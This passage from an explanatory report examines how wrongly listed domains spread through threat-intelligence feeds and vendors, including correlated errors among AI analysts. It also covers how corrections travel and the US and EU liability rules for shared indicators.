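Most of the 372 wrong entries would probably do no harm, because nobody on those networks would try to open the sites. But the entries would cover only about six websites, and all 60 organisations would start blocking each one on the same day. If each organisation had drawn up its own list with the same error rate, there would be just as many wrong entries, but mostly for different websites. The billing firm might then lose contact with one customer's network instead of 60. Wrong entries also accumulate until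 someone removes them. If each stayed for 44 days, as long as Koi Security took to correct its page about MeetingTV, about 16,000 would be in force at any time.

An aggregator collects many feeds and republishes them as one. Organisations want aggregators because feeds overlap so little that no single one covers much. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, cite an average overlap of no more than 4.5% and advise defenders to use as many sources as possible. They collected the indicators for six software flaws from 16 providers.

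The same lack of overlap means that the feeds' errors add up. If five feeds each carry ten wrong entries a day and share almost none of them, a subscriber to the merged feed receives nearly 50 a day. The aggregator may also drop the name of the original source, so a subscriber who wants to check an entry can ask only the aggregator.

### Copying and circular confirmation

Security vendors have long relied on each other's findings. According to a Reuters story that the Lincoln Daily News carried in August 2015, they licensed each other's detection engines, exchanged malware samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal. This helped them find new threats faster, but it also let them adopt other vendors' verdicts instead of examining files themselves.

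Copying becomes circular when the original source relies on a copy. Suppose a well-known vendor adds parcel-invoices.example to its product on Tuesday because the freight company listed it on Monday. On Thursday the billing firm complains to the freight company. An analyst there looks up the domain, sees that the vendor also lists it as malicious, and rejects the complaint. When the billing firm complains to the vendor, the vendor's staff see that the freight company reviewed the domain and still lists it, so they keep their entry too. Each organisation now relies on the other, and neither has any evidence beyond the original log.

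Nobody in this example was especially careless, because a second opinion is normally a good reason for confidence and the vendor's entry doesn't show that it came from the freight company.

### What a repeated flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of the domains an analyst considers are malicious, and that a source flags 90% of the malicious ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 domains, the source flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 18 of the 900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 108 flagged domains, or 83%, are malicious.

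If several sources with the same error rates reach their verdicts independently, each flag multiplies the odds by 45, because a source is 45 times as likely to flag a malicious domain as a harmless one. After $k$ independent flags,

$$\text{odds that the domain is malicious} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.02}\right)^k$$

One flag gives odds of 5 to 1 that the domain is malicious, which is the same 83%. Two flags give 225 to 1, and three give 10,125 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

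If two of the three sources copied the first, the probability stays at 83%. A copier repeats the first source's flag whether it was right or wrong, so the copy adds no information about the domain. A subscriber who assumes the three flags are independent will expect about one mistake in 10,000 such entries, but the real rate would be one in six.

Vendors may check the entries they copy, in which case a copied flag adds some evidence. If a vendor keeps every correct entry and removes half of the wrong ones, its flag doubles the odds that an entry is correct to 10 to 1, or 91%. An independent finding would raise the odds much more.

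The example also shows why a rule such as "block only if three sources agree" can fail. The rule works well against errors that stay in one feed, but it gives no protection against an error that two other feeds have copied. A subscriber can't tell by counting sources whether they agree independently or copied one another.

### AI analysts that look things up

An AI analyst can also copy verdicts from other services. Before it judges a domain, it may look it up in several of them, and if it treats the results as evidence, its verdict will partly repeat theirs. The agents that Amouyal and colleagues tested may have repeated their tools' warnings in this way. If such an agent then publishes its verdict, the next agent to look up the domain will find one more source that lists it as malicious.

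Human analysts do the same, but an agent can do it thousands of times a day. Agents can also take in material that few people would have time to read. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori et al., 2026) used an AI pipeline to turn 13,308 published threat reports into structured data. A similar pipeline could turn a domain listed without evidence at the end of an old blog post into a database entry that other software could find.

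In principle, an AI analyst could also be better than a person at spotting copied listings, because it could compare the dates and wording of them all. It would need to know when each source first listed the domain and on what evidence, which a list of verdicts doesn't include.

### Models that err alike

AI analysts can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's verdicts. If two companies' agents run on the same model and receive similar logs, they are likely to misjudge the same domain. A subscriber to both feeds will then see what looks like agreement between two organisations.

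Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so chance would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The accuracy finding is more worrying for security, because organisations will tend to choose the most accurate models.

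For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a domain is malicious, there is a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' rates of wrongly saying yes, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$\text{both wrong} = ab + r\sqrt{ab(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study 15 models that judged whether simple claims were true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25.

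If two AI analysts each flag 2% of harmless domains and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless domain in 0.04% of cases. With a correlation of 0.25, that rises to 0.53%, about 13 times as many. If their correct flags are equally correlated, two flags give odds of about 17 to 1 that the domain is malicious, or 95%, compared with 225 to 1 for independent sources. The second flag therefore adds more evidence than a copy of the first would, but less than an independent finding. The correlation for domains could be quite different from the one for simple factual claims, so this calculation only illustrates how much a moderate correlation matters.

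Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their answers, such pairs had less correlated errors (0.26 against 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that rate rose slightly.

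Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

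The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted by assuming independence. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions.

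*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested models on questions with clearer right answers. It reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. How often models fail together depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) found that 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics set were missed by all 17 models tested, but that none of 130 graduate-level science questions were missed by all 52 models tested.

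### Shared errors on security evidence

The best evidence from security work is more encouraging. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models the system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models often mistook harmless activity for an attack, but they usually disagreed about which activity. Of these errors, 350 were each made by only one or two models, and 19 were made by four or more. Anand and colleagues suggest that combining several models could reduce false alarms.

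The overlap was much greater between related models. In the logs from a public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 115 of 145 harmless stretches and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, so they must have shared at least 86 errors. The count of errors made by "one or two models" may include many of these shared errors, so it makes the five models look more independent than they are. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each wrongly flagged only 12 of the 145.

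The errors that nearly all the models shared can be traced to names. In 18 of the 19 cases, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. Several models treated a harmless scheduled task called "clear_logs" as suspicious, and GPT-5 mini took a script called "login_keys_64bit.bat" as a sign of password theft. Every AI analyst might likewise misjudge an honest billing firm with a domain name like parcel-invoices.example.

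Vasan and colleagues' results suggest the same. The main errors recurred in all three models they tested, and they blame the way the tasks were posed more than any particular model. If they are right, the errors will persist after a switch to another model, but posing the tasks differently might remove them.

Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kim and colleagues tested models on malicious scripts and found that stronger models reported fewer obviously false indicators, but their remaining errors were more plausible and might need closer checking. A false domain copied from an example in the model's instructions is easy to recognise and discard, but a vendor that only glances at a domain before copying it would be much more likely to accept one that is almost right.

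### The Kaspersky experiment

The best-known test of whether antivirus vendors copy each other's verdicts took place before language models were useful for this work. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, suspected that rivals were taking its verdicts without doing their own analysis. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) reports that Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, made its own product detect ten of them as malware, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, by Kaspersky's account, up to 14 other vendors were detecting the files it had falsely flagged.

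WeLiveSecurity belongs to the antivirus company ESET, which was not among the 14. It called Kaspersky's conduct "a little suspect" and pointed out that several of the vendors had detected only one or two of the files. Vendors that copied everything automatically would have detected all ten. The result shows that a false verdict from one respected company could lead others to adopt it within days, but not that wholesale copying was normal.

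Panda Security's *Automated false positives* accepted the main point, although Panda was a competitor of Kaspersky. It called the spread of false positives between vendors an industry-wide problem and said that no company was immune, including Kaspersky. Doctor Web, another Russian antivirus company, reportedly ran a similar test with two clean files in 2012. According to MalwareTips' *Antivirus Makers Are Really Just a Herd of Sheep, Dr.Web Experiment Shows*, almost half the products on the market flagged both files as infected a week later, though Doctor Web had said they were clean. That account comes from a forum and relies on the word of the company's head, so it deserves less weight than Kaspersky's test.

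Two former employees have separately accused Kaspersky of going on to exploit this weakness. In 2015 they told Reuters that the company had secretly tried to make rival products delete legitimate files, and named Microsoft and AVG among the targets. Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors* reports their claim that this went on for more than ten years and was most intense from 2009 to 2013.

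According to the allegations Schneier summarises in *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware*, Kaspersky's engineers inserted bad code into common and important programs and sent the altered files to VirusTotal anonymously. Rivals' systems would correctly flag an altered file. If it resembled the original closely enough, their products might then also flag the original and remove it from customers' computers.

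Kaspersky denied the accusation, and the public evidence for it consists of the two former employees' claims. But the company itself disclosed the 2010 experiment, which is evidence about copying whether or not the later accusation is true.

### Tracing harmless programs through 30 vendors

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) reported a much more careful test in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They wrote harmless programs that behaved a little like malware that records keystrokes, and submitted them to 30 antivirus companies, malware sandboxes and threat intelligence platforms. Each time a program ran, it contacted a web address containing a code unique to that run and left behind a copy of itself that would add its own code to the first. If a second vendor ran the copy, the address it contacted listed both runs in order, which showed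 that the file had passed from one vendor to the other.

Twenty of the 30 vendors analysed the program, usually within half an hour. Only five of the 30 shared their findings. But four central companies, which the researchers call nexus vendors, collected material from others and redistributed it widely. A single submission to one platform led to 507 runs, about half the experiment's total.

Some sharing was circular. One platform ran the program and shared the copy it left behind, another company ran that copy, and the next copy came back to the platform. About half of the runs took place more than three days after submission, mainly because companies kept sending files back to the central vendors. Verdicts could circulate through the same channels, but the researchers did not measure how often one vendor's verdict led another to keep its own. They warn that resharing "can create the illusion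 of consensus" and advise other researchers to account for it when deciding how many detections count as proof.

Galloway and colleagues also checked whether anyone acted on the addresses. They used nine domains, three for each kind of vendor. Their servers only recorded visits and returned an error message. The researchers repeated the test with a "packed" version of the program, compressed and encrypted as malware often is, and then with a packed copy of WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files. The table shows how long it took for someone to act against the domain in each case.

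| Submitted to | Imitation malware | Same program, packed | WinRAR, packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence platforms | DNS block after 1 hour, suspension after 10 days | Free blocklist after 1 hour, DNS block after 13 hours | Free blocklist after 1 hour, suspension after 9 days |
| Antivirus companies | DNS block after 2 days | Suspension after 11 days | Suspension after 11 days |
| Sandboxes | DNS block after 1 day | Suspension after 8 days | Suspension after 8 days |

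All nine domains ended up blocked or suspended, and a suspension takes a domain offline for everyone. The researchers had designed the first program to look suspicious, so the vendors' reaction to it is understandable. The WinRAR result is more troubling, because the program inside the packing was legitimate. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 detection engines on VirusTotal called the packed files malicious. The engines may have reacted to the packing independently. If so, dozens of products shared a false positive because harmless files had a feature that attackers also like, as happened with the AI models in Anand and colleagues' test.

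The results also show that an error doesn't need much credibility to cause a block. On average, about 27 engines flagged the original program as malicious, but only about three flagged the web addresses it contacted, and about one flagged the domain. The researchers found no statistically meaningful relation between the number of VirusTotal vendors that flagged an address and whether somebody eventually blocked or suspended the domain. In one case they followed in detail, the company that had registered the domain attributed its suspension to its presence on one blocklist. A single entry for parcel-invoices.example on an influential list could matter more than a dozen copies elsewhere.

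### How often errors get copied

There is good evidence that most wrong entries never leave the feed that first published them. If wrong entries overlap between feeds as little as the addresses in Li and colleagues' study did, another feed would pick up about one wrong entry every three days from the made-up feed above, which publishes ten a day. Galloway and colleagues found that more than half of the indicators each vendor produced remained unshared. If vendors generally copied each other's verdicts on domains, the test domains should have collected far more than one detection each.

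The 17% figure is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. The study covered only free services, and paid ones may share less because they often analyse customers' files privately. But the researchers could see sharing only when somebody ran a program or looked up one of its addresses. A company that received a domain from a vendor and loaded it straight into a firewall would not have appeared in their sharing data. More importantly, an error can reach many other parties through a single central vendor. The busiest platform in the study passed programs on to as many as 37 others.

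How far an error spreads therefore depends a great deal on where it starts. If the freight company sends its entry to a small feed, the billing firm will probably lose contact only with that feed's subscribers. Koi, a known security company, published a striking report about MeetingTV, and several resolvers were blocking the domain within a week.

Delays between vendors leave a little time to stop an error. In Galloway and colleagues' test, one antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before passing material to a central vendor. Such a delay is bad for subscribers when the threat is real, but it could give the publisher of a wrong entry time to get a withdrawal to the vendor before the entry spreads further.

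## Who corrects a wrong indicator, and who answers for it?

A withdrawal fully corrects a wrong indicator only if it reaches everyone who holds a copy. Only the original publisher can formally withdraw an indicator, and many copies no longer link to the original. The owner of a wrongly blocked site then has to find the remaining blocks alone. US law offers the owner little help, because a 2015 statute shields companies from lawsuits over the indicators they share and doesn't require those indicators to be accurate.

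### How a correction is meant to travel

Suppose the freight company accepts the billing firm's complaint about parcel-invoices.example three days after listing the domain. To withdraw a STIX indicator, it publishes a new version of the same object:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f0c9a52-6d1e-4b7a-9c48-2e5b7d10af63",
  "created": "2026-11-16T14:05:00.000Z",
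  "modified": "2026-11-19T10:20:00.000Z",
  "revoked": true,
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'parcel-invoices.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-16T09:30:00Z"
}
```

The new version has the same identifier as the original, a later modification time, and a `revoked` field that marks the entry as withdrawn. Under the standard, only an object's creator may publish a new version of it. Revocation is permanent, so a company that changes its mind again has to create a new indicator. Subscribers' software collects the revoked version the next time it requests data, and should then find the copy with the same identifier and lift the block.

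A producer can also give an indicator an end date when first publishing it, so that a wrong one expires even if nobody notices the error. Attackers abandon most domains quickly, so subscribers would lose little protection if the end date were a few weeks ahead. Jin and colleagues found that hardly any producers set end dates.

MISP, the platform that many sharing communities use, can instead lower an entry's score as it ages. Members can choose not to export entries whose score has fallen below a threshold. The usual formula is

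$$\text{score} = b\left(1 - \left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{1/\delta}\right)$$

where $b$ is the starting score, $t$ is the time since a member last reported seeing the indicator, $\tau$ is its lifetime, and $\delta$ controls how steeply the score falls at first. With a starting score of 80, a lifetime of 60 days and $\delta = 1$, the score is 40 after 30 days and drops below a threshold of 30 on day 38.

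The weakness is that $t$ returns to zero whenever a member reports a new sighting. An attacker's abandoned domain gets no visitors, so its score falls. The billing firm's customers keep visiting its site, and if members' sensors report every match automatically, the wrong entry stays near 80. Decay is therefore better at removing outdated entries than wrong ones. A member can mark an entry as a false positive, but somebody has to investigate it first.

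A complaint to a vendor can work very well within that vendor's products. Liu and colleagues studied a vendor whose firewalls all use the same set of verdicts, so one accepted report ended the block on every firewall. But many customers took months to complain, and the correction didn't necessarily reach anyone beyond the vendor's customers.

### Where it stops

The hospital's threat intelligence platform may hold the full STIX object but pass only the domain name to the name resolver. The resolver then has no identifier to match against the withdrawal. Unless the platform also removes the name from the resolver's list, staff still won't be able to open the site, even though the hospital's records show the indicator as withdrawn.

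An aggregator can break the link earlier by giving each entry a new identifier when it merges feeds. The freight company's withdrawal then refers to an object that the aggregator's subscribers never received, and they will learn of the correction only if the aggregator issues its own.

Plain-text lists have no withdrawal message, so the publisher deletes the line. A subscriber that replaces its whole copy every night will drop the entry within a day, but one that only adds new lines will keep it until somebody removes it. Even a subscriber that notices the missing line can't tell whether the publisher found a mistake or retired an old entry.

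The billing firm can't fix this by contacting everyone who blocks its site, because it doesn't know who they are. Blocked visitors see an error page, but the site's owner sees only a drop in visits. The publisher of an open feed may not know who downloads it, and a vendor has commercial reasons not to name its customers. MeetingTV's founder had to work through the vendors one at a time.

Researchers have paid little attention to correcting indicators after they have been shared. Vasan and colleagues sorted 123 academic papers on threat intelligence into three stages. Forty-four dealt with collecting evidence, 16 with producing and sharing intelligence, and 71 with using what others had shared, with eight papers counted twice. In this scheme, recipients check intelligence for correctness before they use it, but no stage covers reporting what they find to the producer or other recipients.

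### What sharing rules ask of contributors

The guide that Johnson and colleagues wrote for NIST is one of the few documents that recommend corrections. It calls for a quick way to update indicators and withdraw incorrect ones. It also advises organisations to decide in advance what they may share, with whom, and how to remove sensitive details. But the guide is voluntary, and a community that ignores it faces no penalty.

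Most communities label what they share using the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red restricts information to the people in the exchange. Amber restricts it to the recipient's organisation and any clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green lets recipients share within their wider community, and clear sets no limit. The labels don't indicate accuracy, so a contributor can correctly label either a guess or a well-documented finding amber. A label can also hinder a correction, because a hospital that received parcel-invoices.example under amber may not be allowed to show the entry to the billing firm.

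The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme has left most of the checking to recipients. When the programme was new, the Department of Homeland Security said it favoured speed and volume over validation because its partners had said they would vet what they received. The department added a reputation score if it had useful information about an indicator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) quotes the programme's broad definition of an indicator as any technical sign that "suggests" an attack is coming, under way or may already have succeeded.

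Participants agree to the programme's terms in writing and then connect its software to their own security equipment. A hospital that sets this connection to block will block entries that the government expected it to check. By default, the programme hides who submitted an indicator. This makes companies more willing to contribute, but it means a wrongly listed business can contact only the government.

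Reviews published in 2020 and 2022 by the department's inspector general found that the indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. That context would also help recipients recognise a mistake. The inspector general has also looked for breaches of privacy, and the Congressional Research Service notes that recent reviews found no personal information shared illegally.

Sector centres typically require members to maintain confidentiality and follow the Traffic Light labels. They can exclude a member for leaking, which is easy to define and directly harms other members. But a centre that punished members for posting a wrong domain in good faith would soon receive fewer posts, so members mostly rely on each other's reputations.

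### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a company share indicators with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. A company that shares with the government generally must use the Department of Homeland Security's system to get this protection.

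To share an indicator "in accordance with" the Act, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so, according to the U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* and the provisions that follow it. It must also protect the data from unauthorised access and respect any lawful restrictions that the sender placed on it. It doesn't have to check that the indicator is right, and the immunity has no exception for negligence. A company whose AI analyst shares verdicts without human review would therefore seem to have the same protection as one with a careful human team. The Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence.

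A wrong entry still seems to count as a cyber threat indicator, though the billing firm's lawyer could argue otherwise. The U.S. Code (2024) defines the term as information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat, and an honest billing firm's address doesn't identify one. But another part of the Act refers to indicators that prove "to be in error", which implies that a wrong indicator is still an indicator. Immunity that didn't cover wrong entries would also be little use to a company that made an honest mistake. A deliberate lie is easier to exclude, since somebody who lists a rival's domain to hurt the rival isn't sharing for a cybersecurity purpose.

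The protection for blocking is less explicit. The Act authorises a company to run defensive measures on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent, but the immunity section mentions only monitoring, sharing and receiving. The Congressional Research Service's summary is broader and includes protective actions among the protected activities. The difference probably matters little to the hospital, which is generally free to refuse connections to its own network. It matters more to a vendor that blocks a site for thousands of customers.

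The Act also creates no duty to act on an indicator, so a hospital that waits for a person to review an entry takes on no new liability under the Act.

Congress requires federal agencies, but not private companies, to have procedures for promptly notifying everyone to whom they sent an indicator that turns out to be wrong. The agencies don't have to notify the owner of the listed domain. They must, however, have procedures for notifying any American whose personal information they share in violation of the Act.

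Two other provisions make mistakes harder to catch or trace. The U.S. Code allows controls that delay the government's real-time sharing only if the heads of all the agencies involved agree to them and apply them uniformly, which makes it hard for one cautious agency to add a check. The Code also exempts indicators shared with the government from public-records laws, so the billing firm can't use a records request to find out who reported its domain. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a report can reveal that its contributor has been hacked, but it also protects careless contributors.

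### The Act in December 2026

The Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extended it again. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a House spending bill introduced on 8 December included an extension. The bill would fund the government until 19 March.

The original ten-year term of CISA 2015 ended on 30 September 2025. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that a law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed the Act for a year from that date of expiry. Shortly before that year ended, a stopgap bill extended the Act to December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Matishak counts a handful of lapses in two years. A retroactive renewal covers what companies shared during a lapse, but a company deciding whether to share during one can't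 be sure Congress will renew the Act retroactively.

The disagreement in Congress has little to do with the accuracy of shared indicators. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and DiMolfetta reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. The Congressional Research Service lists several changes Congress could consider, including a longer term, broader definitions and compulsory sharing for some companies, but none would require anyone to correct a wrong indicator.

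### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

Courts have dealt most fully with wrong security labels in a dispute between Malwarebytes and Enigma Software, which both sell programs for removing malware. Malwarebytes didn't flag Enigma's products for eight years. In October 2016 it changed its criteria, and its software began to quarantine two of them as threats and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma sued two days later. That December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' product, and Malwarebytes began to block all of Enigma's web domains as malicious.

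This history comes from Enigma's complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*. At the motion-to-dismiss stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so none of the rulings below decided whether the labels were wrong.

| Year | Court | Ruling |
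|---|---|---|
| 2017 | District court | Dismissed the case because Section 230 protects companies that filter content |
| 2019 | Appeals court | Reversed, because Section 230 doesn't protect blocking driven by hostility to a competitor |
| 2021 | District court | Dismissed the case again because the labels were opinions |
| 2023 | Appeals court | Reversed in part, because "malicious" and "threat" can be false statements of fact |
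| 2024 | District court | Let the claims of false advertising, deceptive practices and interference with business go forward |

Section 230 is a 1996 law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but it also protects services that block material they consider objectionable. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal of the 2019 ruling. The 2023 decision was two to one. MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor* quotes the majority's view that Enigma had alleged disparagement "for commercial advantage by making misleading statements of fact". The judges agreed with Malwarebytes that one label, "potentially unwanted program", was too vague to be true or false.

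The district court's order of 6 June 2024 is the latest ruling to have drawn much public comment, though a later settlement or minor ruling might have gone unnoticed. The judge had to decide whether a warning inside a security program could count as advertising. Malwarebytes showed the warnings during a free trial, beside a button inviting the user to upgrade, and Enigma argued that Malwarebytes was frightening users about a rival's product to sell its own. The judge called it a close question and sided with Enigma. Enigma cited hundreds of complaints from its customers as evidence that the labels misled people.

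The law professor Eric Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, argues that Section 230 should have ended the case at the start. He points out that the judge's reasoning would make every threat warning in a free trial, even a correct one, an advertisement. He expects that most security companies will never again label another security company's product a threat, even when the label is right and would help customers.

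That prediction is plausible but applies to few wrongly listed sites. Enigma got past Section 230 because the companies were rivals, and most wrongly listed sites don't compete with the vendor that lists them. A vendor that copied Koi's entry for meetingtv.us and blocked the domain in good faith would still have a strong defence under Section 230. Goldman also notes that a company may be unable to sue a non-competitor for false advertising.

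The 2023 ruling helps MeetingTV in one respect: its case is in the Southern District of California, which must follow the same appeals court, so a defendant there will find it harder to argue that "malicious" is merely an opinion. But MeetingTV runs online meetings, while Koi sells protection against harmful software, which makes it harder for MeetingTV to rely on the ruling. Palo Alto Networks' description of Koi's report as research rather than an attack on a competitor also sets the case apart from Enigma's.

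### European rules

EU law also encourages sharing, but it doesn't grant blanket immunity as American law does. The NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and health, requires member states to let organisations exchange indicators voluntarily within trusted communities. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does the same for banks and other financial companies. Under both, participants notify their supervisor when they join such an arrangement, but neither law sets a standard for how accurate the indicators must be.

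The rule closest to a duty to correct a wrong indicator is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A network address can count as personal data if someone can link it to an individual. An organisation that holds inaccurate personal data must correct it if the individual asks, and must pass the correction on to everyone who received the data unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If asked, it must also tell the individual who those recipients are.

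For a person whose home address was blocklisted by mistake, this provides most of what an owner in the United States lacks. But it doesn't protect companies, so the billing firm would have no such right over its domain. The exceptions also matter, because the publisher of an open feed can reasonably say it doesn't know who downloaded the list.

### Would liability make the lists better?

The case for liability starts with the fact that the company that could prevent a mistake may not bear the loss. Suppose checking an entry takes $5 of an analyst's time and one entry in 100 is wrong. Checking 100 entries then costs $500 and prevents, on average, one wrong listing. If that listing would cost the billing firm $10,000 in lost business, the checks are clearly worth doing. But the freight company would have to pay for them, so it will skip them if it considers only its own costs. AI analysts strengthen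 the argument because they make entries cheaper to produce without reducing the harm each wrong one does.

But the publisher doesn't collect the benefits of its correct entries either. If one of the other 99 entries saves a hospital from ransomware, the freight company earns nothing from it. A company that had to pay for its wrong warnings but earned nothing from its correct ones might sensibly stop publishing. Volunteers who run free feeds would have the most reason to stop.

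Lawsuits can be expensive even when the publisher mostly wins. In *e360 Insight v. Spamhaus*, an email marketer sued the non-profit organisation Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus stopped defending the case because it disputed the court's authority over it, and in 2006 a federal judge in Illinois awarded e360 $11.7 million. An appeals court cut the award to three dollars in 2011. Spammers and malware distributors can also afford to sue, and a small publisher might remove a correct entry to avoid years in court.

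It's less clear how much immunity encourages sharing. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may share less if the Act expires, and industry groups evidently value the protection. But the government's programme shrank drastically after 2020, when one federal agency stopped contributing, even though the immunity was in force. Comparing the volume of sharing before and during the Act's repeated lapses since September 2025 could provide a better test.

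A narrower rule could make publishers liable for ignoring a well-supported complaint, but not for an honest original mistake, as long as they investigated promptly, withdrew the entry and notified the recipients they knew about. Publishers could still issue warnings quickly, and vendors would have a reason to answer people like MeetingTV's founder. The main objection is that attackers would complain too, and a nervous vendor might remove entries without checking them. The 98% acceptance rate in Liu and colleagues' study doesn't show whether vendors would do this, because the complaints came from the vendor's customers, who wanted to reach the sites, rather than from the sites' owners.

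Such a rule would also have to cover vendors that copied the entry. If it applied only to the original publisher, Koi could have ended its responsibility for meetingtv.us by editing its blog post in February, while other companies kept blocking the domain. The domain's owner would still have to find every vendor if each one became responsible only after receiving a complaint.

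## Which safeguards prevent wrong blocks, and what do they cost?

No single safeguard stops most wrong blocks, and each one lets some threats through, delays protection or takes up analysts' time. Lists of popular domains miss most of the errors customers report. Requiring a second source keeps errors low but excludes many new threats, which are the entries most worth sharing. A newer check uses a language model to look for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate. It found thousands of errors at one vendor, but it can't help a firm with no web presence.

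### When a block is worth its cost

The hospital that receives the entry for parcel-invoices.example can go wrong by blocking a harmless domain or by letting a malicious one through. Let $p$ be the probability that the domain is malicious, $C_1$ the cost of a wrong block and $C_2$ the cost of a missed threat. Blocking then costs $(1-p)C_1$ on average, and not blocking costs $pC_2$, so blocking is cheaper when

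$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

Suppose a wrong block does the hospital 1 unit of harm, because a clerk can't open an invoice and has to telephone, and a missed threat does 10. The hospital should then block the domain if the chance that it's malicious is above 1/11, or about 9%, even if it's probably harmless. If the domain belonged to the laboratory that returns the hospital's blood tests, a wrong block might do 50 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to 50/60, or about 83%.

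The hospital doesn't count the billing firm's losses. If a wrong block makes the hospital lose 1 unit and the firm lose 49 in business, the threshold based on the total loss of 50 is again 83%, but the hospital will still use 9%. It will therefore block many domains for which the expected harm to others outweighs its own benefit.

The hospital doesn't know these costs precisely. A phishing page that nobody falls for does no harm, while ransomware could close wards. The hospital also chooses one setting for a whole feed, so it applies the rule to the feed's average entry. The formula still helps compare safeguards, because some improve the estimate of $p$ and others reduce the cost of being wrong.

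### Popular domains

Most vendors exempt popular domains from blocking. The vendor that Liu and colleagues studied exempts domains that stay among the million most popular for 30 days, the million domains its customers look up most, well-known services, and a small set of domains that its staff chose.

These lists can't easily be extended to cover the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues merged four public popularity lists, counting every domain that had ever appeared on any of them, and the merged list covered at most about 38% of the domains in customers' complaints. Combining more lists would therefore bring limited gains. The figure doesn't measure how many errors the vendor's allowlists prevented, because it includes only errors that had already got past them. Liu and colleagues also warn against extending the lists to five or ten million domains, because the existing lists of one million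 already include many malicious domains.

A site's popularity is also weak evidence of who controls a particular page on it. Customers filed 2,125 complaints about sites on weebly.com, a popular service where anyone can build a website. Exempting all of weebly.com from blocking would fix those errors, but it would also protect every attacker who opened an account there.

The vendor lets some of its detectors override the allowlist. To see what a stricter policy would do, Liu and colleagues took the 16,033 flagged names from early 2025 for which a web search returned something useful, and looked them up on Tranco, a widely used list of a million popular domains. It contained 114 of them:

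| What the vendor's researchers concluded | Names on Tranco |
|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 6 |
| Legitimate site that attackers had hacked | 8 |
| Malicious | 14 |
| Could not tell | 86 |

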